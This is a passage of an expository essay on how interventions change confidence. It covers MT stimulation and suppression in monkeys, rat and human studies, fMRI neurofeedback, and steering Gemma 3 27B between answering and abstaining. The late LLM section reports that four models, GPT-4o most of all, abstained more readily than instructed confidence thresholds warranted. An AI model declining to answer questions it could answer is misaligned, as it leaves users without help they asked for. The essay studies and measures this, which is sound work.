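| Adds 0.5 to the log-odds of taking the bet | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.46 | Unchanged |
| Pushes only the direction response | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.34 | More often preferred |

Only added evidence makes the sure bet more likely for one direction and less likely for the other. A laxer threshold lowers the whole curve, and a push towards the sure bet raises it. Added evidence also hardly changes the average over the three conditions, from 0.40 to 0.38, and the monkeys' overall rate hardly changed either.

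This avoids a problem with abstention rates, which can shift by the same amount whether an intervention raises confidence, lowers the threshold or biases the response. Here the evidence has a sign, and confidence depends on its size. An intervention on the evidence should therefore raise confidence on some trials and lower it on others, and the experimenter can predict which.

A change in the monkey's threshold for taking the bet can't explain these results by itself, because the current also shifted direction choices on trials where no bet was offered, by about the same amount as on trials when the monkey declined the bet. A threshold that fell when the monkey leaned towards the preferred direction and rose when it leaned the other way could produce the same betting pattern. But the current would also need a separate effect on direction choices that happened to match its effect on the threshold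 from site to site.

The monkeys were more sensitive to the motion when they declined the bet than when it was not offered, both with and without current, so they could still opt out of the less reliable trials during stimulation. This is evidence against another possibility, that the current dictated the answer on a fraction of trials regardless of the dots' motion. Those answers would not depend on the evidence, so opting out when the evidence was weak would do less to improve the answers that remained.

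### Adding real motion, and using too much current

Fetsch and colleagues also took the same measurements while changing the visual evidence itself. In 42 further sessions, they left the electrode off and added coherent motion in one direction on half the trials. The added motion ranged from 5% to 40% coherence across sessions, to cover the range of effects they had seen with current. They still rewarded the monkeys according to the direction the dots would have had without the added motion.

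The added motion moved the choice curve and the sure-bet curve sideways by similar amounts, as the current had. It also shifted choices about equally whether or not the sure bet was on offer, and the monkeys were again more sensitive after declining the bet. This control is valuable because it does not depend on a theory of confidence. If the current works by adding evidence about motion, its effects should resemble those of adding motion, and they mostly did.

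The one discrepancy was that the current, unlike added motion, made the monkeys about 17% less sensitive to the motion and slightly lowered the peak of the sure-bet curve.

Fetsch and colleagues ran another control to test whether the monkeys were able and willing to opt out more often than they already did. If they weren't, their failure to do so under stimulation would mean little. At eight sites in one monkey, the researchers followed the usual block of trials with a block at 75 microamperes. A current that strong spreads to neurons with many preferred directions, which blurs the signal instead of pushing it one way.

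Accuracy fell, and the proportion of sure bets rose from 0.45 to 0.49. The curve mostly widened rather than shifting sideways, and sure bets increased most clearly for the strongest motion, where the monkey would normally have been confident. The overall rise is small and comes from one animal, but it shows that this monkey could use the bet to report a loss of confidence caused by the current.

### Predicting the choices from the bets

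In the most demanding test, Fetsch and colleagues first fitted the accumulation model to the choices and bets on trials without current. They then let the current change the motion strength in the model by a fixed amount and change the noise in the evidence. They set both amounts using only the sure-bet choices on stimulated trials. They left the threshold and the relation between accumulated evidence and confidence as they were on trials without current.

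The model then closely predicted which directions the monkeys chose under stimulation, with and without the bet on offer, although it had not been fitted to any of those choices. In the best fit, the current was equivalent to adding motion of 11.2% coherence.

In most steering experiments, researchers describe a change in behaviour as a change in confidence after seeing it. Here, the change in the monkeys' bets implied how much evidence the current must have added, and therefore how much their direction choices should change. If the current had changed the bets by relaxing the monkeys' threshold for betting, there would have been no reason to expect that change in their direction choices.

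Fetsch and colleagues also fit a model in which the current could change the threshold. The fit did not improve enough to justify the added flexibility, so the main pattern can be explained without a change in threshold. A small change could still have gone unnoticed, particularly in a model that could also adjust the noise.

### How noise can raise confidence

The model needed extra noise to explain the lower peak. With the normal variance of the noise in the evidence set to 1, the current added an estimated 0.24 and the added motion only 0.04.

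Noisier evidence can make a monkey more confident, so that it takes the sure bet less often. Noise scatters the running total away from zero, in one direction or the other, and the monkey treats a total far from zero as strong evidence. If the variance for the invented monkey rises from 1 to 1.24, its probability of taking the sure bet when there is no net motion falls from 0.52 to 0.47. Its confidence has risen for the most ambiguous dots, but its accuracy has not improved. When there is motion and the sure bet isn't offered, accuracy falls from 84% to 82%.

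This works only if the brain does not register that the evidence has become noisier. Fetsch, Kiani and Shadlen state this condition in *Predicting the Accuracy of a Decision*, where they say the monkey must keep converting evidence to confidence in the same way on every trial. An animal that knew about the extra noise would trust large totals of evidence less.

Weakening the signal has the opposite effect on the bets. If the invented monkey's evidence averages 0.5 instead of 1, its accuracy drops from 84% to 69% and it takes the bet on 46% of trials instead of 34%. Fetsch and colleagues explain the 75-microampere result similarly, but they needed a more elaborate model to fit it. A loss of accuracy can therefore go with higher confidence if the intervention adds noise, or with lower confidence if it removes signal.

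The noise explanation is plausible but less certain than the sideways shift. A slightly looser threshold would also lower the peak, and a little spread of current to neighbouring columns would also reduce sensitivity. The main point in favour of noise is that it explains both effects with one change, but Fetsch and colleagues do not know how the current would produce the noise. Evidence from people makes the explanation more credible, because Rahnev, Maniscalco and colleagues (2012), in *Direct injection of noise to the visual cortex decreases accuracy*, likewise found lower accuracy together with higher confidence. Rahnev cautions in a later review that researchers disagree on how to interpret such dissociations.

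### A bias can move both curves too

The monkeys' behaviour shows a limit of the sideways-shift test. On trials without current, they came to favour the null direction, as in the experiments of the 1990s. Fetsch, Kiani and Shadlen think the monkeys were biased towards that choice, not that they saw null motion.

Yet that bias, which was probably not perceptual, shifted the sure-bet curve as well as the monkeys' choices. On trials without current, they took the sure bet most often when there was a little motion in the preferred direction, just enough to offset the bias and split their choices evenly. With no net motion, they leaned towards the null direction and took the sure bet less often.

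A matched shift therefore shows that the intervention changed something that both choices and confidence depend on, but not that the monkey saw different motion. Fetsch and colleagues distinguish confidence about the world (is the motion leftward?) from confidence about the decision (should I choose leftward?). The sure bet measures confidence about the world only to the extent that the monkey's expectations about reward reflect what is on the screen.

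A head start in the running total of evidence, like the one Hanks and colleagues found when they stimulated LIP, could also move both curves. Viewing time should help to distinguish a head start from an effect like extra motion. Extra motion keeps adding evidence while the dots are visible, whereas a head start is the same size on every trial, so it is equivalent to a smaller change in coherence when the monkey watches for longer. For MT, reaction times already give good reason to think that the current adds to the evidence as it comes in.

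The 2014 experiment inferred the decision variable from behaviour alone. Cicmil and Krug propose a more direct test, recording from LIP while stimulating MT. If the current acts like extra motion, LIP activity should build up as it does when an experimenter adds real motion to the dots.

Fetsch and colleagues also could not rule out that the monkeys felt the current, since other researchers have trained monkeys to detect stimulation in several brain areas. If the monkeys did feel it, they did not use it to correct their answers. In addition, the task never records a direction and a confidence report on the same trial, so when a monkey takes the bet, the experimenter doesn't find out which direction it had favoured.

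The experiment does not locate neurons that encode confidence, either. The neurons near the electrode respond to motion in particular directions, and stimulating them changed confidence because it changed the evidence the brain uses to work out confidence. A separate confidence signal may exist at a later stage of processing, but the results do not show whether it does. An intervention can therefore change an animal's confidence, even under strict controls, by acting on neurons that do not encode confidence. A steering vector might similarly make a model more confident by adding evidence for one of the answers.

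### Silencing the neurons instead

Testing whether monkeys normally depend on MT for their bets as well as their choices requires suppressing some of its activity. Fetsch, Odean and colleagues did this in the 2018 paper *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*. They used a virus to make MT neurons produce a protein that suppresses their firing under red light. In 23 sessions with two monkeys, they shone a weak laser on small groups of neurons with similar preferences during half the trials of the betting task.

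If MT supplies evidence for both choices and confidence, suppressing it should shift both curves in the opposite direction from stimulation. Suppression did this, but only weakly and under some conditions. On trials where firing near the light fell by more than about 45%, the choice curve shifted by the equivalent of 2.1% coherence and the sure-bet curve by 2.9%. Most individual sessions, taken as a whole, showed no reliable effect.

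While collecting the data, the researchers noticed that the effect seemed to wear off. They compared early and late trials in the ten sessions that were long enough, and short and long viewing times in the first 500 trials of the sessions. The table gives the shifts in percentage points of coherence. Negative shifts are in the direction that suppression should produce.

| Trials | Shift in choices | Shift in sure bets |
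|---|---|---|
| First 500 trials of a session | −3.5 | −3.8 |
| Later trials | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Short viewing times | −4.7 | −5.7 |
| Long viewing times | −0.6 | +0.4 |

When the dots stayed on for more than about 350 milliseconds, the laser had almost no effect on the monkeys' answers and bets, although it was still working. In the ten long sessions, it suppressed firing slightly more on late trials than on early ones. Short and long trials also began with the same degree of suppression, and the monkey could not know in advance how long the dots would last.

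Fetsch and colleagues conclude that areas that receive MT's output had compensated for the suppression. They doubt that the monkeys learned this from missed rewards, because the monkeys earned about 4% more on laser trials than on other trials. They suggest instead that the brain treats the suppressed activity as unreliable and draws on other neurons, in MT or elsewhere. On this account, the change at first takes a few tenths of a second on each trial, and later in the session it happens from the start of each trial. They call the account speculative, and it is not yet supported by recordings from the areas that would have to compensate.

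The analysis also deserves some caution because Fetsch and colleagues looked at early trials after noticing the pattern there, and they describe one of their cut-offs for the strength of suppression as arbitrary. The difference between early and late trials survived a correction for multiple comparisons, for both choices and bets, so chance is not a very likely explanation, but the exact sizes of the shifts are less certain.

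In this experiment, the effect on bets faded sooner than the effect on choices and seemed to reverse for a while, although the reversal was not statistically significant. Fetsch and colleagues raise the possibility that choices and confidence draw on partly different evidence. The effects are so small that a real difference is hard to tell from noise, and the closer match between choices and confidence under stimulation remains the better evidence for a shared source.

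Because monkeys can compensate, a lack of effect is weak evidence here, as it is for LIP. An experimenter who averaged over whole sessions and all viewing times might have concluded that monkeys don't need these neurons to judge motion or assess their confidence. The early, brief trials suggest that monkeys normally use these neurons but can manage without them when the signal becomes abnormal.

Stimulation seems to provoke less compensation than suppression. Fetsch and colleagues reanalyzed one monkey's 2014 data and found that the current's effects on choices and bets stayed stable throughout the sessions. They could not tell whether the two methods differed because the current excites neurons while the laser suppresses them, or because one method is electrical and the other uses light. Either way, the lasting effect of stimulation is evidence that added MT activity is enough to change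 confidence. The brief effect of suppression is the only evidence from the betting task that confidence normally depends on MT activity.

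## Brain interventions that change confidence but not accuracy

The current in MT shifted the curves for monkeys' choices and bets sideways together, as expected if it added evidence. Other experiments have changed how confident an animal or a person appears without changing how well they do the task. These results don't establish that the interventions changed confidence itself, because a change in how the subject reports confidence would also leave performance unchanged.

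### First-order and second-order accounts

In a theoretical paper of 2017, Fleming and Daw distinguished theories of confidence by whether the same evidence produces both the choice and the confidence in it. In a *first-order* account it does, as in Kiani and Shadlen's model of the betting monkeys, where both come from the same running total of evidence, x. In a *second-order* account, a separate process evaluates the choice, using evidence y that is related to x but not identical to it:

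confidence = P(choice is correct | y, choice)

A first-order observer with two options should never be less than 50% confident, because evidence against its choice would have made it choose the other option. A second-order observer can choose, then consult y and realise it has probably made a mistake.

The accounts also predict different effects of interventions. Changing y changes confidence but not the choice, while adding to x also changes some choices. An intervention that changes confidence but not accuracy therefore seems to favour a second-order account.

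The obvious alternative is that the intervention changed the report. To compare the two explanations, suppose that the invented monkey, which is right on 84% of trials, now rates its confidence "high" whenever it is more than 80% sure and "low" otherwise.

*Meta-d′* measures how well ratings separate right from wrong answers. It is based on d′, which in signal detection theory is the distance between the average evidence for the two stimuli, in standard deviations of the noise. For the invented monkey, d′ is 2. Meta-d′ is the d′ that a first-order observer would need for its ratings to separate right from wrong answers as well as the subject's ratings do. If the ratings use all the evidence behind the choice and nothing else, meta-d′ equals d′.

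| Change | Accuracy | "High" when right | "High" when wrong | Meta-d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 74% | 28% | 2.0 |
| Threshold for "high" falls from 80% to 70% | 84% | 85% | 49% | 2.0 |
| A later stage adds 0.54 to the log-odds of being correct | 84% | 85% | 49% | 2.0 |
| Signal and noise both grow by 64%, unnoticed | 84% | 85% | 49% | 2.0 |
| 39% of "low" ratings become "high" at random | 84% | 84% | 56% | 1.6 |

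Accuracy is the same in every row. Lowering the threshold, boosting a separate confidence signal, and amplifying the evidence together with its noise (a change to a first-order observer) all give the same ratings and meta-d′. A random push towards "high" makes the ratings less informative.

A stable meta-d′ is consistent with either a change in confidence or a change in threshold. A fall in meta-d′ is evidence against a pure change in threshold, but it could come from either noise in the confidence signal or interference with the report.

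### More escapes after silencing the pulvinar

In *Responses of pulvinar neurons reflect a subject's confidence in visual categorization*, Komura and colleagues (2013) studied the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus that exchanges signals with the visual cortex. Their monkeys categorised what they saw and, in one version of the task, could choose an "escape" option. Pulvinar neurons responded less on trials when the monkeys escaped, and most of these neurons did not track what the monkeys were seeing. When the researchers silenced the pulvinar, the monkeys escaped more often but categorised the stimuli as accurately as before.

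This could reflect lower confidence, a higher threshold or a push towards the escape option, as could a change in a model's abstention rate. Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014) point out in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence* that silencing the pulvinar may have made the monkeys less willing to take risks or less attentive.

Independent evidence suggests that the pulvinar affects which responses an animal prefers. In *Effects of Pulvinar Inactivation on Spatial Decision-making* (2013), silencing the dorsal pulvinar produced a strong bias towards targets on the same side as the silenced tissue when both sides offered equal rewards. A larger reward on the other side reduced the bias. This makes a response bias a serious possibility in Komura's task, but it doesn't show that one occurred there, because the 2013 experiment had no escape option.

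A higher escape rate also doesn't show whether the monkeys were escaping on the trials they were likely to get wrong. Testing that would require comparing accuracy with and without the opt-out available, as Kiani and Shadlen did.

### Rats that wait for a reward

Lak and colleagues designed a task to get a choice and a graded report of confidence from a rat on the same trial. The rat sniffed a mixture of two odours and went to a left or right port, depending on which odour was stronger. A correct choice brought water after a delay of between half a second and eight seconds. After a wrong choice, the rat got no water and no signal that it was wrong, so it had to decide how long to wait before giving up. This waiting time was the report of confidence. To measure it for correct choices too, the researchers withheld the water on 10–15% of correct trials.

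The longer a rat waits in vain, the more likely it is that it chose wrongly. It should leave when the expected rate of reward from waiting drops below the rate k that it could earn by starting new trials. If C is its confidence and D is the time constant of the delays (1.5 seconds), the best waiting time is

W = D × [ln(C/(1 − C)) + ln((1 − kD)/(kD))]

If a rat can earn a reward every 15 seconds by moving on, it should wait 6.6 seconds when it is 90% confident and 3.9 seconds when it is 60% confident. If rewards come twice as fast elsewhere, both times drop by 1.2 seconds, to 5.4 and 2.7 seconds, because k appears only in the second term. A rat that became less patient in this way would leave earlier whether its choice was right or wrong.

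Lak and colleagues used the drug muscimol to silence the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, in rats. In the four rats whose implants were in the right place, neither accuracy nor the group's average waiting time changed. But the rats waited for less time than before when they were right and for longer when they were wrong. An AUROC-based index that used waiting time as the confidence signal also fell significantly.

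The five rats with misplaced implants served as controls. In two of them, the drug also reached the piriform cortex, which processes smell, and their accuracy dropped. In the other three, it missed both regions and had no detectable effect. So the task was sensitive to losses of accuracy, and the effect on waiting did not come from the drug or the surgery alone.

Lak and colleagues thus have good evidence against a changed threshold, though from few animals. The rats' waiting times no longer tracked whether their choices were right. The orbitofrontal cortex may compute confidence, or receive it from elsewhere and use it to set how long the rat waits. Lak and colleagues leave this open, but think other regions probably compute choice and confidence together and pass the result on.

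Masset, Ott and colleagues propose a stricter standard in *Behavior- and Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal Cortex*. To support an animal's judgements about its own decisions, a confidence signal should appear whichever sense supplied the information and guide more than one kind of behaviour. Silencing the region and measuring only waiting time does not test whether the signal meets this standard.

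### Magnetic pulses and the motor side of the report

Transcranial magnetic stimulation lets researchers interfere with the human cortex through the skull. A coil held against the head produces a brief magnetic pulse that induces a current in the tissue below. In *Action-Specific Disruption of Perceptual Confidence*, Fleming, Maniscalco and colleagues (2015) aimed single pulses at one hemisphere's dorsal premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements.

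Volunteers judged which of two noisy patches contained a striped pattern, answered with the left or right hand, and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The pulse came either 100 milliseconds after the patches appeared or immediately after the answer. Each side of the brain mainly controls the opposite hand, and the pulse sometimes hit the side that controlled the answering hand and sometimes the other side. In a second experiment, volunteers instead judged whether stripes were horizontal or vertical, in case the pulse had drawn attention to one side of the screen in the first. The analysis included 17 volunteers from the first experiment and 18 from the second.

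The pulses did not affect accuracy or bias people towards one hand. But when the pulse hit the side of the brain that controlled the unused hand, the gap between average confidence ratings for right and wrong answers was smaller, by about 0.2 points in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second. Fleming and colleagues emphasise lower confidence in correct answers. Their fitted coefficients support this in the second experiment, where confidence in correct answers was about 0.2 points lower. In the first experiment it was only about 0.03 points lower, and most of the narrowing came from higher confidence in wrong answers.

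In the pooled experiments, meta-d′/d′ was lower when the pulse hit the side that controls the unused hand (p = 0.02). Pulses to the primary motor cortex, which is closer to the movement itself, had no such effect in another 17 people.

A general change in how people used the rating scale is a poor explanation, because such a change should not depend on which hand had just answered. The side of the pulse also did not affect how quickly people gave their ratings. However, the pulse acted on a region that prepares responses, and activity there may be part of the evidence for confidence. If so, a pulse to the side controlling the unused hand may have strengthened the evidence for the answer not given. But that should also have lowered confidence in wrong answers, which did not happen consistently. Fleming and colleagues suggest that the pulse may instead have added noise to the ratings, pulling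 confidence in right and wrong answers towards the middle.

Noise explains worse confidence ratings more easily than better ones. Di Luzio, Tarasi and colleagues (2022), in *Human perceptual and metacognitive decision-making rely on distinct brain networks*, gave 51 people repeated pairs of pulses, timed to strengthen a connection between two brain areas. Strengthening the connection from the parietal cortex to early visual cortex raised meta-d′ relative to d′ by 0.46 and did not significantly change sensitivity to motion. Delivering the two pulses at the same moment had no effect on either.

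A bias towards high or low ratings could not produce that improvement, since it contains no information about which answers are right. The statistical evidence for a difference between the groups is modest (p = 0.046), but this is the right kind of result to support a claim about confidence. When Di Luzio and colleagues instead strengthened the connection from the human counterpart of MT, people became more sensitive to motion. Their confidence rose for right and wrong answers alike, and meta-d′ did not increase relative to d′.

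### Training people to move along a decoded direction

*Multivoxel neurofeedback selectively modulates confidence without changing perceptual performance* (Cortese, Amano and colleagues, 2016) describes the closest equivalent in brain research to adding and subtracting a confidence vector. Unlike the experiments above, this one came close to raising and lowering confidence at will along a chosen pattern of activity.

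They first scanned 17 people who judged the direction of moving dots and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The scanner measured blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, in small blocks of tissue called voxels. For each person and each of four regions in the frontal and parietal cortex, the researchers trained a classifier to tell high from low confidence:

f = θ₀ + θ₁v₁ + θ₂v₂ + … and P(high confidence) = 1/(1 + e^(−f))

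Here v₁, v₂ and so on are the activity levels of the voxels. The weights θ₁, θ₂ and so on form a direction in the space of voxel activity, and moving along it raises the classifier's estimate. Cortese and colleagues built the classifier used for training only from trials with correct answers, as Kumaran and colleagues did with their steering vector.

Ten people went on to the training. On each trial they had six seconds to "manipulate" their brain activity somehow to enlarge a disc that then appeared on the screen, and a larger disc earned them more money. Nobody told them that the disc's size depended on how closely their activity matched the pattern for high confidence or, in other sessions, for low confidence. Since P(low) is 1 − P(high), low-confidence training rewarded movement along the same direction with the sign reversed. Each kind of training took two days, with at least a week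 between the two kinds, and half the participants started with each. Participants reported strategies such as counting or thinking about food, and could not guess better than chance which training they had done first.

The participants did the dot task outside the scanner before and after each kind of training. Confidence ratings rose after high-confidence training in nine of the ten people and fell after low-confidence training in seven. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, the probability that at least 16 of the 20 would go in the trained direction is 0.006. Accuracy did not detectably change.

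Training raised confidence more than it lowered it. In the first week, high-confidence training raised ratings by about 0.4 points, and low-confidence training had an effect about 40% as large. Effects were much weaker in the second week, so Cortese and colleagues multiplied the second-week changes by about 2.6 before averaging. After this adjustment, the rise was clear (p = 0.0009), but the fall was only just significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.047). A two-sided test of the fall would have given a p-value of about 0.09.

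People who produced the target pattern more successfully on the second day of a training block also tended to change their confidence ratings more (r = 0.68). That figure pools high- and low-confidence training, so part of it reflects the difference between the two. The correlation was 0.70 within high-confidence training and 0.08 within low-confidence training. The evidence that movement along the direction caused the change in ratings is therefore much stronger for high-confidence training.

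None of these results is an independent replication. *Decoded fMRI neurofeedback can induce bidirectional confidence changes within single participants*, a companion paper by the same group, analyses the same data. It also reports each person's classifier accuracy, which ranged from 53% to 86% across regions for the ten who did the training (chance is 50%). Some participants were therefore learning to follow a rather unreliable direction.

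The procedure also differs from steering in two important ways. First, an experimenter who steers a model adds a known vector, whereas these participants found their own way to enlarge the disc, and any activity that increased f would work, whatever else it contained. Second, the ratings changed in later tests, with no scanner running, so it is not known whether the pattern was present at the time. Cortese and colleagues suppose that the dots had become associated with the pattern, because participants saw random dots during the training.

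### Confidence or the rating scale?

Cortese and colleagues give several reasons to think that the training changed more than how participants used the rating scale. One is that it mainly affected ratings of wrong answers, whereas they would expect a general tendency to give higher ratings to affect right and wrong answers more evenly. This argument is weak because a lower threshold for "high" ratings can also affect wrong answers more. Lowering the invented monkey's threshold raised the share of "high" ratings nearly twice as much for wrong answers as for right ones, because more of the wrong answers lay just below the threshold.

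The analysis of meta-d′ is more useful. Meta-d′ fell significantly after high-confidence training (p = 0.017), which a change in threshold alone would not cause. But a tendency to choose higher ratings regardless of the evidence would also lower it, as in the last row of the table. Meta-d′ did not change after low-confidence training (p = 0.98), so a higher threshold would explain the effect of that training. The difference between the two kinds of training was not significant (p = 0.13), and with ten people it is hard to say whether the two kinds worked differently.

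The task also reassigned the rating keys on every trial, so the participants cannot have learned to press a particular key. They could still have come to favour the upper end of the scale. They didn't know the purpose of the experiment, so they probably weren't trying to please the experimenters, but their threshold for giving a high rating could have changed without their noticing.

Cortese and colleagues think it is hard to settle by experiment whether the training changed only the "readout" of confidence, since a critic can raise that objection against any behavioural measure. They conclude that the training changed confidence itself and possibly, to a limited extent, how people reported it. The results are compatible with that conclusion, but they don't exclude a change mostly in how people reported confidence.

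They also take the results as support for a second-order account, in which confidence arises after the perceptual decision. Their scans offer some separate evidence. They trained another classifier to tell which direction of motion a person had seen, and used the size of its output to measure the strength of the motion signal. That measure predicted whether answers were correct, but it did not reliably predict confidence in any brain region. On a simple first-order account, it should have predicted both. But the scanner measures the signal only coarsely, and finding no relationship with confidence is weaker evidence than finding one would have been.

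Confidence can also change independently of accuracy without a separate evaluation. *Tuned inhibition in perceptual decision-making circuits can explain seemingly suboptimal confidence behavior* (Maniscalco, Odegaard and colleagues, 2021) models a circuit that keeps one total of evidence for each answer. The difference between the totals determines the choice, but confidence depends only on the total for the chosen answer. If the totals are 12 for right and 8 for left, the circuit chooses right with a confidence signal of 12. Adding 5 to both totals leaves the difference at 4, so the choice stays the same, but the confidence signal rises to 17.

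This way of computing confidence fitted data from several published experiments better than one that used the difference for both purposes. An intervention on ordinary evidence could therefore raise confidence without changing accuracy. This probably didn't happen in the neurofeedback experiment, where activity in visual areas only weakly predicted how well people produced the target patterns. But because it is possible, unchanged accuracy cannot establish a second-order signal, even when the change in confidence is real.

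Cortese and colleagues suggest a test that does not use the rating scale. People who combine two sources of information tend to give more weight to the one that seems more reliable. Someone whose confidence in the dots had really increased should therefore rely on them more when another cue is available, while someone who had only begun to give higher ratings should weigh the two cues as before.

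## Steering a language model between answering and abstaining

Kumaran and colleagues could both add and subtract a known vector in Gemma 3 27B on the same question, whereas the neurofeedback participants had to work out for themselves how to produce the target pattern. This experiment was part of a larger study of when models decline to answer, and their case that the vector acts on confidence also draws on the other parts.

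### Four phases

The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 difficult factual questions. Kumaran and colleagues turned them into multiple-choice questions by having a smaller Gemma model write three wrong options: one similar to the right answer, one dissimilar and one unrelated. They used 1,000 questions for calibration and another 1,000 for the main experiments.

In Phase 1, the model had to pick one of four options. Its confidence was the probability it gave that option after temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. The constant was 4.1 for GPT-4o and 5.1 for Gemma. Both models were overconfident, and constants above 1 correct for this by pulling the probabilities closer together.

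Phase 2 added a fifth option to the same questions. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer among the options, and told the model to choose 5 if it didn't see a clearly correct one. Every question actually had a correct answer.

Phase 3, the steering experiment, used the Phase 2 prompt and 500 of the questions. It tested only Gemma because steering requires access to a model's activations.

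Phase 4 tested whether models could follow an explicit confidence threshold. The prompt instructed the model to judge silently how likely its answer was to be right, and to choose option 5 if that likelihood was below a stated percentage, which ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. Option 5 now meant asking a better-informed model for help.

Kumaran and colleagues ran Phases 1, 2 and 4 on GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They also tried Llama 3.1 70B but excluded it from the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions in Phase 2.

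### Predicting abstention from an earlier measure of confidence

Kumaran and colleagues used the model's confidence in Phase 1 to predict which questions it would decline in Phase 2. Phase 1 did not include the fifth option, abstaining, so that option cannot have affected the confidence measure.

For GPT-4o, confidence predicted abstaining more strongly than the other predictors tested. These were the question's difficulty, measured by how often GPT-4o answered correctly over 20 runs with the options in different positions; how closely text from Wikipedia matched the question; and ten numbers summarising the question's wording and topic. With all predictors on the same scale, the coefficient for confidence was −0.99 and the largest of the others was 0.11. A rise in confidence from 0.7 to 0.8 went with a drop of about 12 percentage points in the probability of abstaining.

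Confidence also predicted abstention in the other three models, but fairly weakly in Gemma. Adding confidence to a regression on difficulty alone raised Gemma's pseudo-R² from 0.026 to 0.084, where zero means that the predictors don't help. Gemma's fitted threshold was also low, at 0.38, a confidence level at which GPT-4o would usually have abstained.

### The steering experiment

The vector contrasts 25 high-margin with 25 low-margin questions, where the margin is Gemma's confidence in its best answer minus its confidence in abstaining. Kumaran and colleagues applied it to one layer at a time, at strengths of up to 2 in either direction.

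The researchers took the activations from Phase 2, when Gemma could abstain, to capture the confidence signal while the model was using it to decide whether to answer. The 50 questions were not among the 500 on which they tested the vector.

Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the 500 questions. With steering, the abstention rate, averaged over layers 30 to 40, fell almost linearly from 66.5% to 7.0% across the range of steering strengths (r = −0.99). The effect peaked at layer 31 of 62. Kumaran and colleagues take this mid-network peak as a sign that the vector acts on an internal variable well before the model computes its output.

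Without steering, the best of the four answers had an average probability of 0.37, and abstaining had 0.25. Adding the vector raised the probability of the best answer and lowered that of abstaining, and the two changes were strongly negatively correlated (r = −0.89).

### The mediation analysis

Kumaran and colleagues recognised that the vector might have changed the rule for abstaining instead of the confidence that the rule uses. To separate these, they ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. Write R for the probability of the best real answer and A for the probability of abstaining. The analysis has two intermediate variables:

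M₁ = (change in R) − (change in A)

M₂ = P(abstain | R, steered curve) − P(abstain | R, unsteered curve)

M₁ is the shift of probability from abstaining to answering. For M₂, they fitted one curve relating abstention to R without steering and another with steering, and took the difference between the curves at the same R. It is meant to capture a change in the decision rule. They then fitted

log-odds(abstain) = c′X + b₁M₁ + b₂M₂

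where X is the strength of steering, negative for subtraction.

Each unit of steering strength raised M₁ by 0.107, and each unit of M₁ lowered the log-odds of abstaining by 5.15. The effect through M₁ was therefore −0.55, or 67.1% of the total effect of −0.82. The effect through M₂ was −0.22, or 26.2%, and the direct effect was −0.32. These three effects add up to −1.09 rather than −0.82, which Kumaran and colleagues attribute to the non-linear scale of log-odds. The size of the direct effect is unclear because their confidence interval for it, −0.24 to −0.09, excludes their estimate of −0.32.

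When they controlled for question difficulty, the share passing through M₁ rose slightly, to 71.0%. They conclude that steering acts mainly on confidence and leaves most of the decision rule unchanged.

### Instructed thresholds

Phase 4 addresses the same question by varying the stated threshold and leaving the activations alone. The models abstained more often as the threshold rose, and Phase 1 confidence still predicted which questions they would decline. For GPT-4o, adding confidence to a regression on the threshold raised the pseudo-R² from 0.11 to 0.24, and the standardised effects of confidence and threshold were about the same size.

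The regression also gives the threshold at which a model with confidence C is equally likely to answer and abstain:

T* = shift + scale × C

If a model had accurate confidence and followed the instruction exactly, its scale would be 1 and its shift would be 0, so at 80% confidence its T* would be 80%.

| Model | Abstention in Phase 2 | Fitted threshold in Phase 2 | Scale in Phase 4 | Shift in Phase 4 | T* at 80% confidence |
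|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 77% | 1.80 | −97.6 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 38% | 0.66 | +1.0 | 54% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0% | 74% | 1.05 | −8.5 | 76% |
| Qwen 80B | 43.8% | 68% | 1.49 | −52.3 | 67% |

All four models abstained too readily by this standard, GPT-4o most of all. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it was as likely to abstain as to answer with a prompt that required only 46% confidence.

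Under the original Phase 4 prompt, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues therefore had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt and used the one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. They did not choose it for how well confidence predicted abstention, so the choice doesn't explain away the effect of confidence. But that effect was small in Gemma, the only model they steered. Adding confidence raised its pseudo-R² only from 0.342 to 0.368, the smallest gain of the four models.

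Kumaran and colleagues infer from Phase 4 that instructions change how a model uses its confidence without much changing the confidence itself. The evidence is indirect because they measured confidence in a separate run, Phase 1, with no threshold in the prompt, so the Phase 4 instructions could not have changed the measurement. That measurement still predicted the model's choices in Phase 4, which shows that whatever the model used there resembled its Phase 1 confidence. They accept that the instructions may also have altered confidence somewhat.

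### Why the case is a serious one

The steering result is more convincing when combined with evidence of how models decide to abstain without steering. In four models, confidence measured before option 5 (abstaining) was available predicts whether the model chooses it, even when instructions raise or lower the threshold for abstaining. If models already use confidence to make this decision, a vector built from high- and low-confidence questions probably changes abstention by changing confidence. The alternative explanation, that the vector merely pushes Gemma away from option 5, would not account for the predictive relationship in the four models.

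The vector is also built from only correct answers, balanced across options 1 to 4, so it shouldn't simply encode the difference between right and wrong answers or a preference for one of those numbers.

Gemma also gave its chosen answer a larger share of the probability that went to the four real answers in the high-margin group (about 73%) than in the low-margin group (about 40%). The vector therefore very probably carries some information about how strongly Gemma favoured its answer, though it may carry other information too.

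It remains uncertain whether that part of the vector caused the steering effect. The objections below come from the method as Kumaran and colleagues describe it, not from a published critique.

### A mediator that shares its source with the response

Gemma answered by greedy decoding, which means that it always gave the option with the highest probability. It therefore abstained whenever A was greater than R. M₁ is the change in R − A caused by steering, so on any question

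R − A with steering = (R − A without steering) + M₁

If R is 0.37 and A is 0.25 without steering, the difference is 0.12, and Gemma will abstain under steering exactly when M₁ is below −0.12. Temperature scaling doesn't affect this, because it keeps the options in the same order.

M₁ and the unsteered probabilities thus determine the response. Whatever a vector encodes, it can change how often Gemma abstains only by changing M₁, so finding that much of the effect passes through M₁ is not evidence that the effect passes through confidence.

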